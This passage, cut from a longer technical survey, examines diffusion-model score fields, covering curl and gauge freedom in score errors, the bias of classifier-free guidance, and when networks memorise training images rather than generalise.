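This derives the deterministic sampler more directly, but Vuong and colleagues acknowledge that the training and sampling steps are identical to those of score matching followed by the probability flow. It also doesn't explain the curl. The velocity −x − ∇log p is itself the gradient of −½‖x‖² − log p, so a network whose output has curl misses this target by exactly as much as it misses the score.

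One of their supporting arguments is weaker than it looks because it equates two different weightings. They say that regression on a velocity makes it natural to weight all timesteps equally, as Ho and colleagues did. But Ho and colleagues gave equal weight to errors in the noise prediction. In the notation y = ax + bε, these errors are b times as large as those in the velocity, so the two weightings nearly agree at high noise and differ greatly at low noise.

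### Errors that leave the density unchanged

The flow picture helps explain how a field with curl can still generate good samples. The density at a point changes only if the number of particles arriving differs from the number leaving, so an error that moves particles without net inflow or outflow anywhere doesn't change the density.

Horvat and Pfister (2024), in *On Gauge Freedom, Conservativity and Intrinsic Dimensionality Estimation in Diffusion Models*, turned this into an exact condition. If the network's field is the score plus a remainder r, the density evolves correctly when the flow p × r has zero divergence, which means no net outflow at any point. Expanding the divergence and dividing by p gives

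∇·r + r·∇log p = 0 at every x.

"On gauge freedom, conservativity and intrinsic dimensionality estimation in diffusion models" proves that any vector field with a finite mean square under the density p splits in exactly one way into a gradient and a remainder r that satisfies ∇·(p r) = 0. The two parts are orthogonal. For any function φ, the average of r·∇φ is the integral of p r·∇φ, and integration by parts turns this into minus the integral of φ∇·(p r), which is zero. Adding such a remainder to the score doesn't change the distribution of the samples. The paper calls this a gauge freedom, after the potentials in electromagnetism that physicists can change without changing anything measurable. Sampling is therefore exact if and only if the gradient part equals the score.

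Their Gaussian example shows how large a harmless error can be. Suppose that at some noise level the data have two independent coordinates with mean zero, x₁ with variance 1 and x₂ with variance 4. The score is (−x₁, −x₂/4). Now add the field

r = (−x₂, 4x₁).

The divergence of r is zero, because its first component does not depend on x₁ and its second does not depend on x₂. The dot product of r with the score is x₁x₂ − x₁x₂, which is also zero, so r meets the condition everywhere. It carries particles around the ellipses on which x₁² + x₂²/4 is constant. These are the contour lines of the density, and as many particles enter each stretch of an ellipse as leave it.

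The combined field fails both tests for a gradient. The off-diagonal entries of its Jacobian are −1 and 4, which should be equal, and its loop integral around a circle of radius 1 is 5π, or about 15.7. The mean square of r is 4 + 16 = 20, compared with 1.25 for the score itself. Such a network would look very inaccurate by average squared error, yet it would produce the right densities.

The remainder has to change with the noise level. If more noise raises the variances to 2 and 5, the harmless field becomes (−2x₂, 5x₁), and the old one would distort the density. The guarantee also covers only the distribution of samples, so under the deterministic sampler the added rotation sends the same starting noise to a different final image. The guarantee requires infinitely small steps too. A straight step of h times r moves outwards off the ellipse and multiplies x₁² + x₂²/4 by 1 + 4h². With h =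 0.1 that is an increase of 4 per cent per step, so a sampler with few steps turns some of the rotation into extra spread.

A field can be a gradient and still be the wrong score. The field (−2x₁, −x₂/4) is a gradient, but it is the score of a Gaussian in which x₁ has variance ½ instead of 1.

### How much of the error affects the samples

Khelifa and colleagues applied the same split to the error of an imperfect network, meaning its output minus the true score. They call the gradient part observable and the remainder, also known as the solenoidal part, invisible. Their main theorem replaces the whole error in the standard bound on sample quality with its gradient part:

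KL(data ‖ samples) ≤ ½ ∫ g² E‖gradient part of the error‖² dt.

The proof tracks how the divergence changes as the noise falls. The error affects the divergence's rate of change only through the average of error · ∇log(p/p̂), where p̂ is the density of the network's samples. The second factor is a gradient, so the invisible part of the error contributes nothing to this average. The fresh noise in the sampler shrinks the divergence. If I is the mean square of ∇log(p/p̂) and G is the mean square of the error's gradient part, the divergence grows at a net rate of at most g²(√G√I − ½I), which never exceeds ½g²G. Adding this up over the noise levels gives the bound.

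The new bound was tested on a mixture of eight Gaussians in the plane, where the scores can be written down and the true divergence computed on a fine grid. The tests added artificial errors whose gradient and invisible parts were known. The new bound held within numerical error and ranked the cases almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.99), while the standard bound ranked them poorly.

For trained image models nobody knows the true score, so they estimated the gradient part with a second network, the critic, which outputs a single number φ. Training the critic maximizes

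2E[∇φ · error] − E‖∇φ‖²,

which is largest when ∇φ equals the gradient part, and the maximum is that part's mean square. The unknown error can be replaced by the gap between the network's output and the training target −ε/σ. That gap is noisy, but it enters the formula only in the first power, so the noise averages out. A critic with limited capacity gives an estimate that is too low.

The table gives the rank correlation between each measure of error and sample quality on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Each correlation is computed across 20 checkpoints per training run, then averaged over three runs. Sample quality is measured by a Fréchet distance (FID), which compares the features that a classifier finds in generated and real pictures.

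| Network | Parameters | FID and full error | FID and gradient part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 1.76 million | 0.76 ± 0.14 | 0.97 ± 0.03 |
| Small | 3.92 million | 0.89 ± 0.01 | 0.96 ± 0.02 |
| Full | 6.27 million | 0.94 ± 0.03 | 0.97 ± 0.02 |

The gradient part tracks quality better, most clearly in the smallest network. All these correlations come from checkpoints of the same training run, during which most measures improve together, so they are weaker evidence about whether the estimate could rank separately trained models.

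Khelifa and colleagues also report that the gradient part falls by two to three orders of magnitude during training, while the invisible part levels off and makes up nearly all of the remaining error. But in their appendix, they compute the "full error" by squaring the gap between the network's output and −ε/σ, and squaring keeps the noise from averaging out. The total therefore includes the unavoidable part of the training loss, which even a perfect network would have. They subtract the critic's estimate from this total to get the invisible part, so all of the unavoidable loss is counted as invisible error. As a control, they trained a wider critic for longer to check whether the original had missed some gradient error, but this doesn't address the noise. Some of the invisible error may still be real, because on CIFAR-10 it rises early in training, while the unavoidable loss stays constant.

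The rank correlations are more robust, because adding the same constant to every checkpoint leaves their order unchanged. But random variation in the total could still change the order when the true differences are small, which would lower the correlation for the full error.

### Whether the measured errors are harmless

Horvat and Pfister proved that errors with curl can be harmless. Vuong and colleagues tried to show that a trained network's errors are harmless. They derived the same condition, ∇·e + e·∇log p = 0, and evaluated its left-hand side for the error e of a latent diffusion model. The error was of order 100, compared with order 1 for the linear drift, but the left-hand side averaged close to zero over 256 noisy samples. They took this as evidence that the error satisfies the condition "statistically". They add in a footnote that individual samples do not seem to satisfy it, and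 that the variance is large at low noise.

The average doesn't show whether an error is harmful, because it is zero either way. Multiplying the left-hand side by p gives ∇·(p e), whose integral over all space is zero if p e fades far from the data. This is Stein's identity. *Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method* (2026) gives the precise conditions, mainly that the field and the resulting expression both have finite averages.

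The Gaussian with variances 1 and 4 provides a counterexample. A network with output (−2x₁, −x₂/4) has the wrong variance for x₁. Its error, in Vuong and colleagues' sign convention, is the true score minus the output, which is (x₁, 0). The left-hand side of the condition is then 1 − x₁², which has mean zero because x₁² averages 1. The condition therefore holds on average but fails almost everywhere, and the network's samples have the wrong distribution.

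It also matters how the paper obtained the true score of the latents, which it does not explain. It might have used the empirical score, or the training target −ε/σ for each sample. The objection holds in both cases, because Stein's identity applies to whichever density the samples follow, including the Gaussian around a single clean latent. If the paper used the training target, part of the large error is noise in the target, and the failure on individual samples is not evidence about the network either.

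The paper later appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. In that version's abstract, Vuong and colleagues still write that such errors "do not necessarily harm density transport" and mention no pointwise test. Such errors can be harmless, but the averaged measurement adds no evidence that they are harmless in this network.

Substituting the learned field for the true score in Stein's identity gives a test of the learned field. For a chosen test field v, the average of ∇·v + v·(learned field) equals the average of v·(learned field − score), so a nonzero average indicates an error in the direction of v. If v is a gradient, only the gradient part of the error contributes, as with Khelifa and colleagues' critic. *Diffusion models for the O(3) nonlinear sigma model* (2026) applies a similar idea to a physics model in which every point of a grid carries an arrow of fixed length.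 It uses Stein's identity to estimate correlations between arrows from a trained network and compares them with reference values. Adding a penalty for the mismatch at separation 1 generally made the estimates more accurate at larger separations too.

### Whether to build the gradient in

A designer can guarantee a true gradient by having the network output a single number and differentiating that number with respect to the image. This requires an extra backward pass through the network on every call. Researchers have disagreed for years about whether the guarantee is worth the extra computation, and Horvat and Pfister review the dispute. Salimans and Ho found in 2021 that networks constrained this way make images of similar quality to unconstrained ones, and most researchers have since left their networks unconstrained.

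Chao and colleagues found measurable curl in unconstrained models and reported that it can make samples worse, although leaving the models unconstrained sometimes helped density estimation. As a compromise, they proposed penalizing the difference between the Jacobian and its transpose. In 2023 Chieh-Hsin Lai and colleagues penalized departures from the equation that links the exact scores at different noise levels. According to Sarkar, this improved both data likelihood and the symmetry of the field. Wenliang and Moran, however, expected little benefit for samples, because the unconstrained field already kept them close to the data.

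The decomposition explains why these results need not contradict each other. The squared error is the sum of a gradient part, which affects samples, and an invisible part, which does not. Removing the invisible part cannot by itself improve an ideal sampler. But a constraint or penalty also changes how the network uses its limited capacity, so the gradient part may grow or shrink depending on the architecture and the data. A sampler with finite steps may also benefit from less rotation.

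A true gradient matters more for combining, sampling from and interpreting models than for image quality. Du and colleagues (2023) combined several models using an energy, the single number whose gradient the network outputs. An energy also lets a sampler accept or reject each proposed move according to how probable it is. Horvat and Pfister followed a tiny cloud of starting noise through generation to count the directions in which the data vary. For a two-dimensional Gaussian placed in five dimensions, the network constrained to output a true gradient behaved correctly, with two of the five measured stretch factors levelling off and three diverging. In the unconstrained network all five levelled off, so the method could not recover the dimension.

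Neither adding parameters nor adding a symmetry penalty fixed this. The experiments used simple shapes such as spheres and tori, and the supporting theorem needs a strong assumption about how two matrices align close to the data. Even so, the results show that a network can generate good samples without its Jacobian describing the geometry of the data. A network that isn't constrained to output a gradient is unlikely to produce an exact one by chance, because its weights would have to satisfy special relations.

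### A check against a known density

Lattice physics offers a firmer test than photographs because the density is known in advance, up to a constant. A configuration of the field has probability proportional to exp(−S), where S is its action, so the score of the clean data is exactly −∇S. In *Diffusion Models for Sampling Near Criticality in Lattice Field Theories*, Tan, Aarts and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary U-Net on such fields in two and three dimensions. As one check, they used the learned score to propose small moves and the known density to accept or reject them, so a low acceptance rate indicates a poor score. They also compared the generated fields with conventional simulations.

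The unconstrained network reproduced most of the measured quantities, with the remaining bias mainly in the average value of the field and, in three dimensions, in the action per site. Tan and colleagues found that samplers with fresh noise gave more accurate correlations between sites than the deterministic sampler, which reproduces any systematic bias in the learned score. The two kinds of sampler would agree if the score were exact, so the gap between them is a sign that errors in the score affect the samples, but it doesn't show how much of the error has curl.

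### Networks that are not told the noise level

When a network receives the noise level as an input, its ideal output is a gradient, so only the network's errors can make its Jacobian asymmetric. This changes if the network does not receive the noise level. Querol, Hayashi and Nagahara (2026) point out in *Give Me a Brake!* that the ideal output is then an average of the ideal outputs for each possible noise level, weighted by how plausible that level is given the input. Each term in the average is a gradient, but the weights also depend on the input, and differentiating them adds a part to the Jacobian that need not be symmetric.

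With added Gaussian noise of unknown strength, the ideal estimate of the noise has a simple exact form. Let q(y) be the density of noisy images over all noise levels together, and S(y) the same density with each level weighted by σ². By Tweedie's formula, the average noise at one level is −σ²∇log p(y), and multiplying by that level's density p(y) gives −σ²∇p(y). Adding up the levels and dividing by q(y) gives −∇S/q, which we can write as

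average noise given y = (S/q) × ∇(−log S).

The first factor, S/q, is the average of σ² given y, which is the network's implicit estimate of how noisy the input is. The second factor is the gradient of an energy. Their product is a gradient only if the noise estimate varies along the same direction as the energy.

Querol and colleagues built this form into equilibrium matching, a method that learns one field for all noise levels. Their network outputs an energy and a positive multiplier. With the larger of two patch sizes, it reached an FID of 46.1 on ImageNet photographs (lower is better), compared with 60.2 for the gradient of an energy alone and 59.0 for an unconstrained network. They attribute the pure gradient's weakness to the symmetry constraint, but that can't be the whole explanation for this model, because the unconstrained network did barely better. The multiplier also slows the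 sampler as it approaches the data, which may account for much of the gain. With the smaller patches, their network was within 1.5 FID points of the unconstrained one.

Curl in the output is always an error for a network that receives the noise level, but a noise-blind network with curl may be closer to its ideal than one without.

### Classifier-free guidance

Text-to-image systems rarely follow the network's own field, because they exaggerate the effect of the prompt c through classifier-free guidance. In terms of scores, the sampler moves along

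guided field = ∇log p(y) + w[∇log p(y|c) − ∇log p(y)],

where w is the guidance strength and both scores belong to the current noise level. If the two scores are exact, the guided field is still a gradient, because it equals

∇log[p(y|c)^w × p(y)^(1−w)].

By Bayes' rule, the expression in brackets is proportional to p(y) × p(c|y)^w, the density of noisy images multiplied by a power of the probability of the prompt given each image. The same formula applied to clean images defines a natural target, a distribution sharpened towards the prompt. To sample from this target, the sampler would need the score of the target with noise added, which generally differs from the guided field. Adding noise averages a density over its surroundings, while guidance multiplies powers of densities, and changing the order of these operations changes the result.

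One-dimensional Gaussians illustrate the difference. Suppose that all images have mean 0 and variance 4, that those matching the prompt have mean 2 and variance 1, and that w = 2. The sharpened distribution is proportional to p(x|c)²/p(x), a Gaussian with mean 2.29 and variance 0.57. Adding noise with σ = 2 leaves its mean at 2.29 and raises its variance to 4.57. The guided field at that noise level is instead the score of a Gaussian with mean 2.91 and variance 3.64. The last row of the table shows the result of solving the deterministic equation from very high noise down to zero, with exact scores and infinitely small steps.

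| Distribution | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Images that match the prompt | 2 | 1 |
| Sharpened distribution | 2.29 | 0.57 |
| Output of the guided sampler | 2.76 | 0.25 |

Even with no network error, the guided samples lie further from the other images than intended and vary less than half as much. The mismatch would disappear if the two original Gaussians had equal variances, but real image distributions need not meet such a condition.

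With guidance, Tweedie's formula also no longer gives the average clean value. At y = 0 and σ = 2, the denoised estimate is 0 without the prompt and 1.6 with it, so guidance gives 3.2. The average clean value under the sharpened distribution, given the same y, is 2.0. The blurred "clean image" that a guided sampler computes at each step is therefore not an average of the images it could end up producing.

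Guidance also changes which of a trained network's errors matter. The guided error is w times the error with the prompt minus w − 1 times the error without it. At w = 4, these multipliers are 4 and 3, and the two errors cancel only to the extent that they are similar. Guidance may also cause an error that had no effect on the distribution of samples to start affecting it. Rotation along the contours of one density doesn't change that density, but guidance gives the samples a different density with different contours, so the same rotation can then carry them from more probable regions to less probable ones.

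## Which score a network learns from a finite training set

A perfectly trained network would output the score of the finite training set (the empirical score) rather than the score of the distribution the set was drawn from (the population score). The field a real network learns may match neither, so "the model learns the score" is ambiguous.

| Field | What defines it | Can anyone compute it? | What an exact sampler makes with it |
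|---|---|---|---|
| Population score | The distribution behind the data | Only for synthetic data and some physics | New examples |
| Empirical score | The finite training set | Yes, with a sum over all training images | Copies of training images |
| Learned field | The trained weights | Yes, with one pass through the network | Whatever the model generates |

### The score of a finite training set

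Let the training images be x₁ to x_N. Noise at level σ turns each one into a Gaussian bell centred on that image, and the noisy density is the average of the N bells. In the gradient of its logarithm, every bell pulls y towards its own centre, in proportion to its share of the density at y:

empirical score = Σᵢ wᵢ (xᵢ − y)/σ²,

wᵢ = exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖²/(2σ²)) / Σⱼ exp(−‖y − xⱼ‖²/(2σ²)).

The softmax turns the distances into positive weights that add up to one. By Tweedie's formula, the ideal denoiser for the training set is Σ wᵢxᵢ, a weighted average of training images. The earlier two-point example is the case N = 2.

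The weights are usually very uneven. Suppose y is a noisy version of x₁, and another training image lies at distance D from x₁. Then x₁ gets about exp(D²/(2σ²)) times the weight of the other image. For D = 20σ this factor is about e²⁰⁰. The noise can happen to point towards another image and raise its weight, but even among a million other images, none is likely to come within a factor of e⁹⁰ of x₁'s weight.

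Once the weight on training image xᵢ is practically 1, the denoiser returns xᵢ, and the probability flow becomes dy/dσ = (y − xᵢ)/σ. The difference y − xᵢ then shrinks in proportion to σ, so the sample moves in a straight line to xᵢ and reaches it when σ = 0. Zhou, Zhang and Wright (2026), in *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models*, call this behavior collapse. They also point out that the empirical score is steep between two training images, where a small change in y can shift the dominant weight from one to the other.

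A larger training set does little to stop the exact empirical score from reproducing training images. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* that the number of images would have to grow exponentially with the dimension of the data. A model that makes new images must therefore differ from the exact minimizer of its training loss. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) adds that the usual reason for stopping training early, to avoid fitting noise in the targets, does not apply here. In high dimensions almost no noise remains around the empirical target, and a model copies training images by fitting the target itself.

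### Two networks with no training image in common

The population score of photographs is unknown, but researchers can test whether the learned field depends on which photographs were in the training set. Zahra Kadkhodaie and colleagues ran this test in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*. They took celebrity portraits from the CelebA dataset, removed near-duplicates, shrank the pictures to 80 by 80 pixels and drew two subsets with no images in common. They trained a U-Net with 7.6 million parameters on each subset, then generated images with both networks from the same starting noise. They repeated this for subset sizes from 1 to 100,000.

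With up to 100 portraits, each network copied its own training set. With 1,000, the generated faces still resembled a training example but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly the same face from the same noise, and it no longer resembled the portraits in either subset. At that size, the denoising error was also the same on training and test images at every noise level. The agreement also held for photographs of bedrooms, and for a smaller convolutional network with 700,000 parameters trained on 20,000 bedrooms per subset. In one example, however, the two sampling paths split about halfway and ended at different faces.

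The experiment measures variance, how much the result changes with the sample, but not bias, the error that remains however the sample is drawn. Kadkhodaie and colleagues define generalization as near-zero variance and warn that good-looking samples do not guarantee low bias. Two networks of the same design, trained the same way, can make the same mistake. For pictures of discs that vary in five ways, an ideal denoiser at low noise would preserve only five directions of variation. Kadkhodaie and colleagues' trained network preserved additional directions, and their number grew as the noise fell.

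Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, found that two networks can produce similar outputs and both be wrong. Their data were strings of symbols from an artificial grammar with five levels of rules, for which an algorithm can compute the exact denoiser. Learning all the rules takes about 10,000 strings, but each network was trained on 1,024, and the two training sets shared no strings. The networks' outputs stayed close until memorization began, although neither network had learned the two deepest levels. Agreement between networks is therefore good evidence that the particular sample matters little, but weak evidence that they have learned the population score.

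### Copying starts late in training

Favero and colleagues also repeated the experiment with faces, using two training sets of only 2,048 faces each, and compared the networks throughout training. At first the two networks generated nearly identical images from the same noise. Later their images diverged, each network's moving towards its own training set. So whether two networks agree depends on how long they train as well as on how much data they have.

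Bonnaire and colleagues measured both effects by training U-Nets with 4 million parameters on 128 to 32,768 greyscale CelebA faces of 32 by 32 pixels. They counted a generated face as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. Image quality, measured by FID, peaked after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of training faces. Copies appeared after about 300 steps per training face, or 300,000 steps for 1,000 faces. By these figures, copying begins before image quality peaks when the training set has fewer than roughly 330 faces. Wider networks reached both points sooner, by the same factor.

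Favero and colleagues independently found the same linear law in U-Nets with half a billion parameters, trained on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 photographs, and in a masked model for text. After 262,144 training steps, 1 per cent of the images generated by the U-Net trained on the largest set were copies, compared with 100 per cent for those trained on smaller sets. When they stopped training on the largest set at the onset of copying, the U-Net produced no copies and had an FID of 5.4.

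They explain the delay by writing the empirical score as the population score plus a remainder. Near each training image, the remainder pulls towards that image. The population score shapes the output for all noisy inputs, so every training example helps the network learn it. The pull towards one image matters only for the noisy inputs made from that image, which are 1/N of the total. It therefore contributes 1/N as much to the weight updates and takes about N times as long to learn. Favero and colleagues prove a lower bound of this form for kernel regression, a simplified model of network training. Bonnaire and colleagues derive the same scaling for a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed.

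By this reasoning, a network should learn an image that occurs k times in the training set about k times sooner than one that occurs once. That fits earlier studies, cited by Zhou and colleagues, which observed that memorized images tend to be duplicates or to lie far from all other training images.

It is less clear whether repetition causes copying. Bonnaire and colleagues trained some networks on the whole set at every step, so that after the same number of steps every network had seen each of its images equally often, whatever the size of its set. Networks with larger sets still started copying later, so Bonnaire and colleagues concluded that repetition is not the cause. Favero and colleagues likewise found that the onset hardly changed between small batches and the full set. But Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, varied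 the batch size from 16 to 128 on CIFAR-10 and found that the number of steps before copying began was inversely proportional to batch size. Together with the linear law, this would mean that copying starts after a fixed number of passes through the training set, as expected if repetition is the cause. The results may hold for different ranges of batch size, but no experiment has yet reconciled them.

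Marion and Wu, in a paper published in May 2026, argue that the field should move from asking why large models rarely copy their training data to asking what a network learns before it starts to copy. They consider the first question mostly settled, because copying starts later in training when the training set is larger, and for large sets it would start only beyond any realistic training budget. They also separate novelty, the absence of copies, from fidelity, the closeness of the samples to the data distribution. A model that outputs pure noise has perfect novelty and no fidelity.

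The first half of this argument extrapolates from tens of thousands of images to many millions, and it applies better to typical training images than to exceptions. Bonnaire and colleagues cite studies in which two large image generators, Stable Diffusion and DALL·E, reproduced a noticeable share of their training data.

The second half has more support from Marion and Wu's own experiments. They trained U-Nets with 3 to 201 million parameters on up to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. The larger networks started copying sooner but also reached better fidelity before that point, so the ratio of parameters to images cannot explain both. Smaller batches and higher learning rates also improved fidelity. Contrary to their predictions, the distance between the generated images and the data fell, rose and then fell again during training, whether measured against the training set or the test set. They did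 not see this on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, and they have no explanation for it.

FID against the training set and FID against the test set also stayed nearly equal while the model went from generating new images to copying training images. A low FID is therefore no evidence that a network has learned the population score, because a set of perfect copies would also have a low FID.

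### Thin shells around the training images

Song, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models*, base their account on the fact that the loss barely constrains a network away from its training inputs. (The first author is Kiwhan Song, not the Yang Song of the continuous-time equations.) They ask where a network departs from the empirical score, and they dispute the common view that it underfits that score everywhere.

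In high dimensions, random noise has an almost fixed length. With d independent values of standard deviation σ, the length is close to σ√d and varies by only about 0.7σ. For a latent of 4,096 numbers, the length is 64σ, give or take 1 per cent. Nearly all noisy versions of an image therefore lie in a thin shell around it, and training inputs come from these shells. Within a shell, the softmax gives nearly all the weight to the image at the centre, so the empirical score points back to that image.

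The shells do not have to be disjoint for the target to be this simple. Song and colleagues say they are disjoint at most noise levels because their radius is much smaller than the distance between images, but that condition is stricter than necessary. Their measure of overlap between two noisy images, exp(−D²/(8σ²)), does not include the dimension. At D = 20σ the overlap is e⁻⁵⁰. Two shells of radius 64σ must cross when their centres are this close, but noise almost never lands where they cross. On ImageNet latents, Song and colleagues found essentially no overlap until noise made up 80 per cent of the mixture, which corresponds to σ = 4.

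Their models were SiTs, diffusion transformers trained by flow matching on latents of ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs. To find out whether sampling stays on the shells, they computed the ratio

r = ‖y − xᵢ‖/(σ√d)

for the training image xᵢ that brings it closest to 1. For noisy training images r stays very near 1. When the largest model, SiT-XL, generated images, r rose above 1 within the first few steps and kept rising. *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) likewise finds that sampling paths and noisy training images occupy different regions.

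Song and colleagues call the space outside the shells the extrapolation region, but a noisy version of any new photograph lies there too. If the photograph is at distance D from xᵢ, the squared distance from its noisy version to xᵢ is about D² + σ²d, so r is about √(1 + D²/(σ²d)), or 1.41 when D = σ√d. A value of r above 1 therefore shows that the sampler is not moving toward a training image, but not that the input is unlike noisy photographs in general.

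They then compared four model sizes (S, B, L and XL), measuring the squared gap between the learned field and the empirical score at 100 noise levels, separately for 1,000 noisy training images and 1,000 sampling paths. As model size increased, the gap shrank on the noisy training images but widened along the sampling paths. They call this contrast selective underfitting. They also added noise to 200 training images and used SiT-XL to denoise them. When the noise share was below 80 per cent, the model consistently recovered the original image.

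Both results lack a comparison with held-out images. On a shell, the empirical score points to the clean image, and a better denoiser gets closer to the clean image whether or not that image was in the training set, so the gap on the shells would also shrink for a network that was approaching the population score. The test with 200 images has the same weakness at low noise, where the noisy picture still shows most of the original. A network that was fitting the training set in particular would have a smaller error on training images than on held-out ones. Bonnaire and colleagues looked for such a difference at low noise and found almost none until overfitting began.

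Synthetic data avoids this problem because its population score is known. Song and colleagues drew 100 points from a Gaussian in 20 dimensions and trained a ten-layer network on them. On the shells, the learned field converged to the empirical score, while its distance from the population score stopped falling. Over the whole data space, the learned field moved towards the population score. This is clear evidence of selective underfitting, but in a very small problem.

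Their most informative experiment varies the size of the region where the network is trained to match the empirical score. They defined this score with 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 100 per class, and kept it fixed. The noisy inputs came either from the same photographs or from larger sets, up to the whole of ImageNet. For an input outside all 100,000 shells, they drew one of the 100,000 photographs at random, each with its softmax probability, and used it as the denoising target. Averaging over many draws gives the empirical score.

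Both a transformer (SiT-L) and a U-Net generated new images when their training inputs came only from the 100,000 photographs, but generated copies of those photographs when the inputs came from much larger sets. The networks could therefore represent a field that leads to copies, and they learned it once training enforced it in the regions that sampling passes through. Limited capacity can't explain why the same architectures generated new images under the ordinary procedure.

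### The guidance paradox

Song and colleagues begin with a puzzle about classifier-free guidance, which amplifies the difference between a network's outputs with and without a class label. On a noisy training image, the empirical scores for the class and for the whole training set are almost equal at most noise levels, since both point to the same image. But the network's two outputs differ clearly along sampling paths. They argue that guidance would have almost nothing to amplify if the network approximated both empirical scores everywhere.

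They resolve it by looking at where the network is trained. With a label, the network is trained on the shells of one class, and without a label it is trained on the shells of all classes. The targets agree on the shells that both cover, but the two learned fields extend differently into the space between shells.

The measurement behind the puzzle compares empirical scores on noisy training images with learned fields on sampling paths, so both the kind of score and the inputs change. Away from the shells, the class-conditional and unconditional empirical scores can also differ, because the nearest image in a class need not be the nearest overall. The puzzle therefore shows that a result from the shells may fail on sampling paths. Showing that the learned difference departs from the empirical one would require comparing the two at the same inputs.

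The distinction between the two regions also helps compare training methods. REPA aligns a hidden layer of the diffusion model with features from a separately trained image encoder. Song and colleagues found that it barely changed a SiT's output on the shells but changed it a great deal along sampling paths, where the output affects the samples, and that it improved FID substantially. Most of this effect would not have been visible from the training loss alone.

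### Underfitting everywhere, or only in places

Zhou and colleagues defend a version of the older view. They argue that a network learns a smoother version of the softmax weights, so that several nearby training images still influence the output at low noise. They cite an experiment in which researchers add noise to two training images, mix the results and denoise the mixture. This produces an image between the two instead of one of them. They also propose smoothing the weights deliberately by dividing the softmax exponents by a temperature.

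The mixing experiment doesn't distinguish between the two views. An equal mixture of two independent noises is shorter than either by a factor of √2, so it lies on neither shell, and both views predict smooth behaviour there.

The network must also depart from the empirical score somewhere on the shells. Sampling starts from pure noise, where the shells of all training images practically coincide. If the sampler followed the exact empirical score, it would stay on the shells until it reached a training image. If it leaves them, the learned score must already have differed from the empirical score while the sampler was still on them, and this happens at high noise.

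If we replace the data distribution with the training set, the earlier bound on sample quality gives a minimum for the network's total departure from the empirical score. For a sampler that adds fresh noise, the weighted error on the shells must be at least twice the divergence from the slightly noisy training set to the samples. If only a fraction f of the samples are near-copies, this divergence is at least ln(1/f). For one near-copy in a thousand samples, that is 6.9, or less than 0.002 per value when spread over 4,096 latent values. A network can therefore be very close to the empirical score on the shells and still make almost only new images, though it can't match that score exactly.

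Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues (2026) formalize this kind of reasoning in *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models*. They prove that a network can't be close to both the empirical score and the population score unless the training set grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. This limits an analogy that Song and colleagues draw with benign overfitting, in which a large network fits noisy training data exactly and still predicts well on new data. Song and colleagues describe the analogy as structural, not literal.

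A linear model with fewer examples than dimensions shows how score matching differs from ordinary regression. In regression, many solutions fit the data exactly, and training can find one with small coefficients. Score matching adds noise in every direction, which leaves only one exact solution. Suppose the population has variance 1 in a direction in which the training images do not vary. At σ = 0.1, the population score in that direction has slope −0.99, while the empirical score has slope −100.

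The theorem gives a trend more than a usable number. It requires at least (8σ√d)^(−d′/2) training examples, where σ is the last noise level of the sampler and d′ is the intrinsic dimension of the data. For 32-by-32 colour pictures, 8√d is about 443. With a last noise level of 0.0045, which corresponds to one of the common settings that Farghly and colleagues mention, 8σ√d is about 2, so any training set satisfies the condition. Their experiments are better evidence for images. When they trained U-Nets of increasing width to convergence on part of CIFAR-10, the test error first fell and then rose. Stopping early removed the rise. Making one network give the same output function over a range of noise levels also reduced overfitting, and lowered the test error as long as the range was not too wide.

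The two views may describe different stages of training. Before overfitting starts, networks do equally well on training and held-out images, so they don't match the empirical score on the shells either. With longer training they match it there, as in the Gaussian experiment, and eventually they copy training images. Song and colleagues train for 400,000 steps by default, or about 0.3 steps per ImageNet photograph, while Bonnaire and colleagues' networks needed about 300 steps per image before they copied. The networks, batch sizes and optimizers differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests the SiT models were at an early stage.

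### Whether photographs have a true score

Song and colleagues call the notion of a ground-truth distribution ill-defined for images and leave it aside. Kadkhodaie and colleagues say only that the distribution is unknown, in which case "the population score" would still have a definite meaning.

The experimenters chose the distribution for the Gaussian experiment and the artificial grammar, but nobody chose one for CelebA. Photographers took pictures of famous people, and the makers of the collection selected and cropped some of them. We could treat the portraits this process would produce if it continued forever as the population, but a different rule for selecting or cropping would give a different density, and there is no reason to prefer one of these densities as the true distribution of faces. The two-network experiment split a single collection, so it supports a claim about portraits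 collected in that way.

The choice of population matters less as noise increases. The score at noise level σ is the score of the smoothed density, so two candidate populations that differ only in fine detail have nearly the same score at high noise. If one has variance 1 in some direction and the other 1.1, the slopes of their scores in that direction are −0.200 and −0.196 at σ = 2, but −0.99 and −0.90 at σ = 0.1. The choice therefore matters most at low noise, where the empirical score is also furthest from that of any smooth candidate.

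A weaker version of the score view needs no explicit population density. We split a collection at random, train on one part and measure the denoising loss on the other. Vincent's theorem applies to the expected held-out loss for any process that could have produced both parts, and the theorem's unknown constant cancels when we compare two networks. The network with the lower held-out loss is therefore closer, up to sampling error, to the score of that process. Marion and Wu note that test loss correlates poorly with visual quality, so this comparison does not rank the networks by how good their images look.

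For photographs, "the network has learned the score" can then mean two testable things. The learned field hardly depends on which images from the collection were in the training set, and the network denoises held-out images about as well as training images. Both were true of Kadkhodaie and colleagues' networks trained on 100,000 faces. Neither assumes that natural images have a true density, but they don't explain why two networks with separate training sets learn the same field. The explanation must be something the networks have in common, which is their architecture, their training procedure and the statistics that both halves of the collection share.

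## Formulas that predict a trained network's images

If two networks with no training image in common learn nearly the same field, something in their design, training or data must determine that field. Researchers can test a possible explanation by guessing a constraint on the network, deriving the best denoiser that satisfies it, and running the sampler with this formula in place of the network. If the guess is right, the formula and the network will turn the same starting noise into the same picture. Kamb and Ganguli (2025) did this in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* for small networks built from convolutions, the layers that compute weighted sums over small neighbourhoods of pixels.

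### The best score under two constraints

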